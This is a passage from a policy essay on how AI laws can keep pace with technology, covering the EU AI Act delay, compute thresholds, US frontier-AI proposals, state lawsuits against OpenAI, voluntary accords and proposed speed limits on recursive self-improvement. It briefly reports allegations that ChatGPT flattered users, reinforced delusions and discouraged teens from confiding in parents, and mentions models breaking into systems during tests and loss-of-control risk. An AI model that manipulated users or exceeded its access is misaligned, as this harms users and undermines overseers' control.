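Passing the law took 3.3 of the 6.6 years before the first high-risk duties apply. The Act then allowed two years for preparation, and an amendment in July 2026 added another 16 months. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains in its preamble that technical standards, official guidance and national enforcement authorities were all late. Faster negotiations could not have prevented those extra 16 months.

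The slow negotiations over the EU AI Act did have the advantage of giving legislators time to address general-purpose models. The 2021 proposal had no separate duties for these models, and legislators wrote most of the final ones after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If the Act had passed within a year, it would have needed a major amendment almost immediately.

### What the 16 months mean

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it doubles four times in 16 months, a 16-fold increase. At METR's latest estimate of one doubling every 129 days, the increase over the same period is about 14-fold. At the older rate of one every 196 days, it is about 6-fold.

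These factors do not measure harm. Hiring software doesn't become 16 times as unfair when a frontier model can complete longer software tasks, and many employers will use the same program throughout the postponement. To estimate the harm, an official would need to know how many people the software assesses, how often it treats them unfairly and how much of that unfair treatment the duties would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software screens 10 million applications a year and unfairly rejects 1% of them, and that the duties would prevent a quarter of those rejections. The postponement would then cause about 33,000 additional unfair rejections. Task length affects this figure only indirectly, for example if more employers adopt such software because AI has improved.

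The postponement can also have effects after December 2027. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the duties.

The factor of 16 is more useful as a warning about how rules are written. A standard that describes in detail how to test the AI systems of August 2026 may be partly out of date before anyone has to follow it.

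### The ban on "nudifier" apps

The same amendment bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban moved much faster. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the dates of the parliamentary steps, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the date of the governments' approval.

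| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the amending law, without the ban |
| Late December 2025 | Grok starts posting sexualised images of women on X |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its amendments to the proposal |
| 13 May 2026 | Governments undertake to accept the negotiated text |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves it |
| 29 June 2026 | Governments approve it |
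| 27 July 2026 | The law enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies |

The ban began to apply about eleven months after the Grok images. Legislators could add it to a bill already under way, which had a firm deadline because the high-risk duties would otherwise have started on 2 August. The ban needed no technical standards or new inspectors, and it could use the Act's existing penalties for banned practices, of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The final vote in Parliament was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), although members were voting on the whole package, not just the ban.

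The EU looks much slower if we count from June 2019, when the DeepNude app appeared. That was almost two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and the original Act did not ban such apps. Legislators moved quickly once a scandal had made the harm impossible to ignore, but waiting for a scandal is a poor way to deal with irreversible harms.

Part of the ban adjusts as technology improves. A company may not sell a system whose purpose is to make these images, or a general image generator that foreseeably produces them, unless the general generator has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble ties adequacy to the state of the art, so the requirement becomes stricter as filters improve, without another vote. Other parts are fixed. The ban does not apply to realistic images in which the person's intimate parts are covered, so it probably leaves out many of the bikini pictures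 that Grok posted.

### General duties with the detail in a code

A legislature can put a broad duty in the law and leave the detail to a document that is easier to revise. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice sets out how they can do so. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from more than 1,000 participants. The experts could revise it in a few months, whereas even the quick amendment to the Act in 2026 took eight months from proposal to law.

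Companies don't have to sign the code. Meta refused to, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply, but the law does not presume that they do. A company that rejects the code has to show regulators in some other way that it complies, which takes time for both the company and the regulators.

Codes can also be late. The experts' code was due by 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties applied. Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail for high-risk systems, but they were not ready, so legislators postponed the duties. Legislators can save time by writing a general duty early, but it may do little until somebody finishes the detail.

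### Lists and thresholds that officials can change

EU legislators can let the Commission change "non-essential" parts of a law through delegated acts. The Commission consults national experts and adopts a text, which takes effect unless Parliament or the governments object. Under the AI Act, they have three months to object and can extend that by another three.

The Commission can use this power to add uses to the high-risk list or change the Act's computing threshold. The 2026 amendment also lets it update the list of AI types that outside assessors can apply to check, "in light of technical progress, advances in knowledge or new scientific evidence". Specialists can make such changes without reopening the political arguments about the rest of the law.

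But the Commission can't add a ban this way, so even a very popular ban on nudifiers needed a full amendment. Legislators have good reason to keep bans for themselves, because bans restrict people's freedom the most. The Commission can also fail to use the powers it has. If it never updates a threshold, it faces no consequences, and the public may not notice that the threshold no longer covers the right models.

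### Scheduled reviews and expiry dates

A scheduled review makes officials look at a rule even when nobody is complaining about it. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider each year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changes. California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting in January 2027.

Annual reviews still leave long gaps. If a new harm appears at a random time, the next review is six months away on average. If an amendment then takes eight months and applies four months later, as with the nudifier ban, the average gap is 18 months. Legislators may also ignore the review's recommendation.

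An expiry date puts more pressure on lawmakers, because the rule ends unless they renew it. A bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After that, states would regain their powers unless Congress extended the override. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about eight times in those three years, so Congress would be deciding about a very different technology.

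But renewal can become routine. In 2001 Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire in 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Useful laws can also lapse by accident. A US law that protected companies that shared information about cyberattacks expired at the end of September 2025, during a dispute over the federal budget, and Congress did not revive it until November. An expiry date therefore helps a rule's opponents, who only have to block its renewal.

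### Supervised trials

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new system under a regulator's supervision. The company gets advice on the rules, and the regulator learns how the technology works before writing more detailed rules. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act during the trial, but it still has to compensate anyone it harms.

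The Act required every EU country to have a sandbox by August 2026. The amendment moved this deadline to August 2027, so these tools for keeping up with AI have been delayed. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office run a sandbox for some systems based on general-purpose models, with priority for smaller companies.

The best-known precedent is the sandbox that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies raised about 15% more capital after they joined. This suggests that a sandbox reassures investors, but we can learn little from it about whether a sandbox leads to better rules or protects customers.

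Trials are also too small to reveal rare harms. If 500 people use a system and none of them suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 6,000 of every million users would be seriously harmed after release. A regulator should use a sandbox to find out how a system fails and to practise supervising it, and should not treat a successful trial as proof of safety.

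### Default rules for missed deadlines

When an agency misses a deadline to write rules, companies usually carry on as before. Kornbluh wants AI laws to include default rules that take effect automatically after a missed deadline, like those Congress wrote for hazardous waste.

In 1984 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency a series of deadlines for setting treatment standards for hazardous waste. The law would ban a waste from landfills if the agency had not set a standard for it by 8 May 1990. The agency issued the last group of standards that day. Because of the threatened ban, companies that would normally have benefited from a delay needed the agency to finish on time.

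The AI Act had a weaker fallback. If standards for high-risk systems were late, the Commission could write its own "common specifications", but the Act did not require it to, and the specifications were late too. Legislators then had to choose between enforcing duties that lacked detail and postponing them. A default rule, such as a simple yearly check for bias in hiring software, could have given them another option. New York City has required such a check since 2023.

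A default can fail if it is too harsh. If it would shut down an industry, companies will lobby to cancel it, and legislators will probably agree. An agency may also publish poor rules just to meet the deadline. The default should be strict enough that companies want the proper rules, but mild enough that people believe it will take effect.

### Computing power as a threshold

Many AI laws use training compute, the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model, to decide which models need the strictest rules. A common approximation is

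training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Above the EU's 10²⁵ | Above California's 10²⁶ |
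| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | No | No |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ (outside estimate) | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ (outside estimate) | Yes | Yes |

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, so it knows early which duties will apply. The figure is hard to dispute, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a US Senate bill under which the Department of Energy would test advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control. The bill sensibly uses training compute to decide which systems need the tests.

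The threshold becomes less accurate as developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on many tests, but its training used about a sixth as much compute, well below the EU's threshold. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, or falling almost threefold each year. If it fell threefold each year, a capability that first required 10²⁶ operations would require about 10²⁵ after two years and 10²⁴ after four.

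How to update the threshold depends on its purpose. A legislature that wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability has to keep lowering it, which would bring in more and more developers, many of whose models would be harmless. If the aim is to cover only the few leading developers, the threshold has to keep rising, because frontier models use several times more compute each year. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵. If the law doesn't state its purpose, officials can't tell whether to raise or lower the threshold.

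The computing power used to run a model is a separate problem. With more of it, a model can reason for longer, try several approaches and check its own work without further training. When AISI raised the token limit in its hacking tests to 50 million, the most capable models could complete much longer tasks, although their training compute had not changed.

Adding this computing power to the training total would not fix the threshold. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters would use 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁷ = 10¹⁹ operations to process 50 million tokens, a millionth of the EU's threshold. An attacker could gain a great deal of capability from compute that would barely change the total. Regulators would do better to test models with large token limits and require developers to know who is buying unusually large amounts of computing.

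The AI Act partly addresses these problems because a model above its threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer can argue that the model does not pose such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as test results or the number of users. SB 53 has no such exceptions, so a highly capable model just below 10²⁶ is outside its frontier rules until California changes the law. Training compute works well as a first filter, but an official needs the power to correct misclassifications.

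### Three American proposals from late 2026

Senator Mark Kelly's plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would replace a single threshold with a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. NIST, the federal standards agency, would develop the scale with the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies and laboratories would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Kelly based the scale on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

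Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It includes mandatory safety frameworks for frontier developers, incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would also give the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger rules.

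California's proposal came a day earlier, in a report that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered in September. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI developers and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Four outside experts advised on the report, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser.

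| | Kelly | Beyer-Jacobs | Report for Newsom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Plan for federal rules | Outline of a federal bill | Recommendations for state law |
| Source of the detailed rules | Federal technical, security and health agencies | Safety frameworks that the law would require | The state |
| Outside checks | Independent examiners inside companies | Testers whom the government assigns | Auditors whom the state licenses |

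Kelly's plan would be the easiest to adjust. Agencies could move a model to a higher level after a bad test result, or add safeguards to a level, without another vote in Congress. Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes", but did not explain in her announcement how it would adapt. California may act first. It already has new laws on independent verification and a register of AI auditors, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

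All three proposals need reliable tests, some of which do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an earlier blueprint on OpenAI's website for relying on unfinished methods, such as measures of loss of control, and on certified assessors who were not yet available. It said the blueprint "compresses what will be a multi-year build into single sentences". The same objection applies to Kelly's six months, since European standards bodies had years to prepare for the high-risk duties and were still late.

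A default rule would make Kelly's deadline more credible. Congress could place every model above a certain training compute in a strict category until the agencies published the hazard levels. Developers would then have a reason to help the agencies finish, and the hazard levels would replace the cruder compute threshold once they were ready.

### Supreme Court limits on federal agencies

A federal law of this kind would have to survive in court. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now have to decide for themselves what the law means. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. A limit on training frontier models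 could easily count as such a question.

Suppose Congress told an agency to regulate "dangerous AI models" and said nothing more. Before 2024, the agency could have defined the term and later updated it, and judges would have accepted any reasonable definition. Now a developer could persuade a judge that the term means something narrower, and the agency would have to follow the judge's reading until Congress changed the law.

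Congress can still delegate power to agencies if it does so openly. In *Loper Bright*, the Court accepted that a law can let an agency define a term or fill in details, with judges checking that the agency stays within its limits. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court rejected a challenge to a broad delegation because the law gave the agency enough guidance. A safer AI law would therefore set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, order NIST to review it every year, and list what NIST has to consider when changing it. Such a law would take more work to draft than one that only refers to "dangerous AI models", but developers would have a clearer idea of what to expect.

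The US can't copy the EU's procedure for delegated acts. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress, on its own, cancel an official's decision. Congress can now overturn an agency's rule only if both houses pass a resolution and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each house override a veto. Since presidents rarely want to cancel their own agencies' rules, Congress has less control than the European Parliament after delegating a power, so it has to put more of its instructions in the original law.

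Kornbluh notes that the Court has also allowed the president to fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. An agency head who tightens a threshold against the president's wishes could be fired for it. Kornbluh proposes giving agencies specific, mandatory duties that people can enforce in court. These rulings concern federal agencies, so California has more freedom in how it delegates powers under its own law.

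### Rules that are easy to loosen

Powers to adjust a rule can also be used to weaken it. A new government could raise a threshold, remove uses from a list or let a rule expire, with less publicity than it would get from repealing a law. Companies affected by the rule can afford to follow every technical consultation, while most voters will never hear of these consultations.

The EU amendment gives this objection some support. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time, and that some civil society groups called the result a retreat from hard-won rights. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it. Raposo (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems,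 and that the amendment gave more time without fixing this.

However, legislators made these changes through an ordinary law, with votes in Parliament and among governments. Fixing the original dates in the Act did not protect them. People with enough votes can weaken a rule with or without flexible procedures. The same amendment also tightened some rules. It added the nudifier ban and gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, including daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

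Rigid rules can also weaken without a vote. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the models with any given dangerous capability, and no minister has to defend that change to the public. An official with the power to adjust the threshold at least has to publish a decision that others can challenge.

Legislators can make rules harder to loosen than to tighten. US law lets the Department of Energy strengthen its efficiency standards for household appliances but not weaken them. The AI Act has a weaker safeguard against loosening. Its 2026 amendment requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product-safety laws already make some of the Act's duties unnecessary, but only if this does not reduce the overall level of protection.

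Under a one-way rule, officials can't easily remove a requirement that turns out to be useless. This conflicts with Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can reverse. Regulators know less about AI than about refrigerators, so AI rules will contain more mistakes. A complete bar on loosening them would therefore be unwise.

Letting officials tighten rules temporarily is a better compromise. Under US drug law, the attorney general can ban a new substance for two years while officials study it, and can extend the ban for a third. This suits a market in which chemists keep altering molecules to avoid existing bans. In February 2018 the government banned a whole class of drugs related to fentanyl this way. Congress extended that ban repeatedly before making it permanent in July 2025. The extensions kept the ban in force while legislators argued, but they also meant that the temporary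 ban lasted more than seven years.

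## Gaining time before new laws take effect

Even a flexible law can take years to pass and come into force. In the meantime, a government can enforce the laws it already has, get promises from companies, strengthen whatever AI might damage, or try to slow AI development. Each approach misses some harms, and a compulsory slowdown would itself need a new law.

### Using existing law

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts, under consumer protection laws, which forbid businesses to deceive customers or treat them unfairly. Florida had sued first, in June, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent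 attacks. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents what they had told it, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It said teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures don't address the states' main complaint, because an average reveals little about the few heavy users who are probably most at risk. OpenAI also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This is a fair point about lawsuits, since a judgment against OpenAI would not bind its competitors.

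Existing law is valuable mainly because officials can use it immediately. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and they did not have to wait for a Republican Congress to agree on an AI bill. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which may later help legislators.

But a lawsuit can take as long as a new law. In October 2023, dozens of states sued Meta over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. The company settled in August 2026 for $18 billion and a promise of stronger safety measures. If the OpenAI cases take as long, they will end in August 2029, when a user who was 15 at the start will be almost 18. A judge can order temporary changes sooner, but the states would first have to show that they were likely to win.

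Consumer protection law is also poorly suited to harms that do not involve customers. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states have accused OpenAI of giving life to "cyberhacking agents". A company hacked by an AI agent may never have bought anything from the agent's developer.

Product liability law lets people claim compensation for injuries from defective products, but US courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. The mother of the 14-year-old who died after conversations with a Character.AI character sued in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question. A 2024 EU directive does count software, including AI, as a product, and applies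 to anything companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Criminal law works best against people who misuse AI. Someone who clones a voice to steal money commits fraud whatever software they use. But most serious crimes require intent, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI intended their models to break into real companies' systems during tests. Existing law also applies mainly after harm has occurred, so it offers little protection against a catastrophe that courts could not remedy.

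### Voluntary commitments

Governments can ask companies for promises that cover gaps in the law. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord has four layers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

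1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, and keep them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal requirements. It also had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the deadlines in the following table (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

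| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee |

The first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, much sooner than any law could have taken effect. But the auditors have no deadline, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract with them on December 31 and then wait a year for the results.

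Earlier promises give some idea of what to expect. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised to define the level at which a risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below that level. By March 2025, 20 companies had signed, and METR counted 12 companies with published policies.

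Some of those policies were incomplete. xAI met the deadline with a draft that covered only future models. It promised a final version within three months but missed that date. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without timely details of its safety testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

Kornbluh considers self-regulation a failure. Her evidence includes a chatbot that told a biosecurity expert how to release a superbug. This shows that dangerous behaviour continued, but not that a company broke a particular promise. The Seoul record suggests a narrower conclusion, that companies mostly did what outsiders could easily check, such as publishing a document by a certain date. Nobody outside could check whether a company would stop developing a model, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own earlier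 commitment to pause.

The White House could therefore make the accord's promises easier to check by asking each company to name its auditor, set a date for the first audit and publish a summary of the findings. Public promises can also become partly enforceable, because a regulator may treat a false claim about safety as deception under consumer protection law. But the promises apply only to the six signatories, which do not include Amazon, Microsoft or the Chinese companies that release the best open-weight models.

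### Strengthening what AI might damage

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and four co-authors, argues that controlling AI developers gets harder over time because more of them can afford to build a model with a given capability. It calls on governments to also reduce the damage a capability does once it has spread, through measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. Against fraud with cloned voices, for example, police could shut down gangs that sell the clones, banks could stop suspicious payments, and victims could get their money back.

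The UK already does some of this. Since October 2024, its banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they suspect fraud. They also have to refund most customers whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim, which gives them a reason to catch fraud. The rules apply whether the criminal used a frontier model, an open-weight copy or no AI at all.

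Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time available for such work an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments can't realistically stop a new capability from spreading beyond the few companies that first reach it, so they should use the time before it spreads to prepare. For hacking, that interval has recently been about four to seven months.

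Cryptographers recently gained time to prepare for a new attack because the company that found it told them before anyone could carry it out. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that it worried cryptographers enough to set up an emergency review group.

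A buffer is useful only if people act during it. In March 2017, Microsoft released an update that fixed a serious flaw in Windows. The WannaCry attack exploited that flaw 59 days later and disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, which run the country's public hospitals. The infected organisations had not installed the update or were using versions of Windows too old to receive it normally.

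Preparing for disease outbreaks can reduce harm even if nobody knows when an attack will come. Regular sewage testing can reveal an outbreak before many patients reach hospital. If infections double every four days, a health ministry that detects an outbreak 12 days earlier starts its response with an eighth as many infections. Such testing also finds natural outbreaks, so the money is not wasted if AI never helps anyone make a biological weapon. This makes adaptation easier to justify than a ban when evidence is weak.

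Adaptation has limits. Defenders get no time to prepare if a developer releases a frontier model with open weights, or if it never tells them what the model can do. Emotional dependence on a chatbot can't be patched the way a software flaw can, and job losses may call for changes to taxes and benefits, which need legislation. If an AI system acted against human control, better defences might contain it for a while, but it would be far better not to build such a system.

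### Proposals to slow development

The most ambitious way to gain time is to slow AI development. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). They wanted governments to have the option of slowing development later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

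By November, some company leaders were asking for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also impose a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Under this limit, as Parekh (2026) describes it in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The government could also block training or deployment of a model whose safety had not kept up with its capabilities. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

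Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that AI has great benefits and can be built safely. In a related proposal the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

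Anthropic has adopted its own, shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. It has also delayed its next generation of models, moving the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

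Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would go much further. Kornbluh describes it as a ban on recursive self-improvement, while *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a permanent ban on superintelligence. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

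The bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Current AI surpasses people at some tasks and does worse at others, so a court would need to know which abilities count. A ban with long prison sentences needs a more precise definition. The bill is unlikely to pass the current Congress, because Republicans control it and have struggled to agree even on weaker rules.

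### How much a 90-day wait would slow research

A 90-day wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers could carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work s times as fast as the old one does. In 90 days with the old model, they would do what would have taken 90/s days with the new one, so the wait costs them

90 × (1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the company does 60 days' worth of work during the wait and loses 30 days.

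| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The calculation is simplified, since some research is limited by computing power rather than by how quickly people or AI systems can work. Still, it shows an attractive feature of Amodei's proposal: the wait barely delays development when AI contributes little to research, and the delay grows as AI's contribution grows. Anthropic's own 14-day version would delay its next model by about a week if the new model doubled the speed of research, so it is more useful for testing the procedure than for slowing development.

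### Objections to slowing down

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. The objection about small models is weak against a law that covers only companies at or near the frontier. The objection about fixed costs is stronger, because a start-up that approached the frontier would suddenly face the same costs as Anthropic. Congress could reduce this problem by funding some of the testing and by not letting the leading companies write the tests.

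A drawback of exempting small models is that a speed limit on frontier companies would not affect the small open-weight models already in circulation.

The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. Trump has warned that stricter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a US company trained two major new models a year, and each doubled the speed of research, two 90-day waits would set it back 90 days a year, a quarter to a half of that lead. The loss could grow each year.

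The lead may shrink more slowly than this suggests. Kornbluh notes that Chinese companies have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models, so slower American progress would also give them less to copy. Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports to China and an attempt to agree on safety measures with its government. The two countries have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but they are still far from agreeing to limit the pace of AI development. A single delay looks manageable, but a permanent rule would be much easier to defend if China adopted a similar one.

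Enforcement may be the greatest difficulty. Outsiders cannot see how a company uses its own model. Officials would have to decide which new models are "significantly more capable", and a company could stop training just below that line. Officials would also have to distinguish forbidden research from permitted safety work, although an engineer could use the same AI-written code for both. Evaluators inside the company could inspect its records and interview staff, which is one reason Amodei includes them in his plan. The employees who signed the July letter asked for help developing the tools for pacing AI, which suggests they did not think adequate ones existed yet.

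### What institutions could do in 90 days

Even if a wait delayed AI by a full 90 days, that would be short compared with most of what governments do.

| Step | Approximate time | Number of 90-day periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory work in Hong and colleagues' trial with novices | 8 weeks | 0.6 |
| White House accord, from signing to first deadlines | 93 days | 1 |
| Hazard levels under Senator Kelly's plan | 6 months | 2 |
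| EU ban on nudifier apps, from the Commission's proposal to entry into force | 8 months | 2.7 |
| First authorised COVID-19 vaccine, from publication of the virus's genetic sequence | 326 days | 3.6 |
| States' suits against Meta, from filing to settlement | 34 months | 11 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3.3 years | 13 |

During the wait, a legislature therefore could not write a law in response to what it learned about a new model. But a testing institute could examine the model, and software companies could fix some of the flaws it found. Health officials could run a trial like Hong and colleagues' if they had already designed it, obtained ethical approval and found a laboratory. An agency could also impose a safeguard if legislators had already specified what would trigger it.

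The speed limit would not lengthen the adaptation buffer for a newly trained model, because it restricts research and not sales. The model's developer could release it on the first day of the wait, and criminals could start looking for ways to misuse it. To give defenders more time, a government would have to delay the release as well, or let hospitals and software companies use the model before everyone else. Anthropic, for example, has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

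Amodei's longer wait also can't help until Congress makes it law, and VandeHei and Allen note that Congress had passed no new AI laws in the eleven weeks after his first call for a slowdown. To benefit from any delay, compulsory or voluntary, a government has to do the slow work before the delay begins. Microsoft released its update almost two months before WannaCry, and another 90 days would have made little difference to a hospital with nobody to install it.

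## The staff, money and access that oversight requires

Public bodies that oversee AI can be as short-handed as that hospital. A law can order an agency to test models, read incident reports and update thresholds, but the agency needs enough staff to do so. A testing institute has to compete with AI companies for engineers, and it needs access to models before their public release. To check whether a company keeps its promises, officials need a legal right to see its records and interview its staff. Tracking slow harms requires a stable budget, because a survey that loses its funding after two years is too short to show a slow trend. Officials also need enough independence to publish bad news, and a link to a regulator or minister who can act on it.

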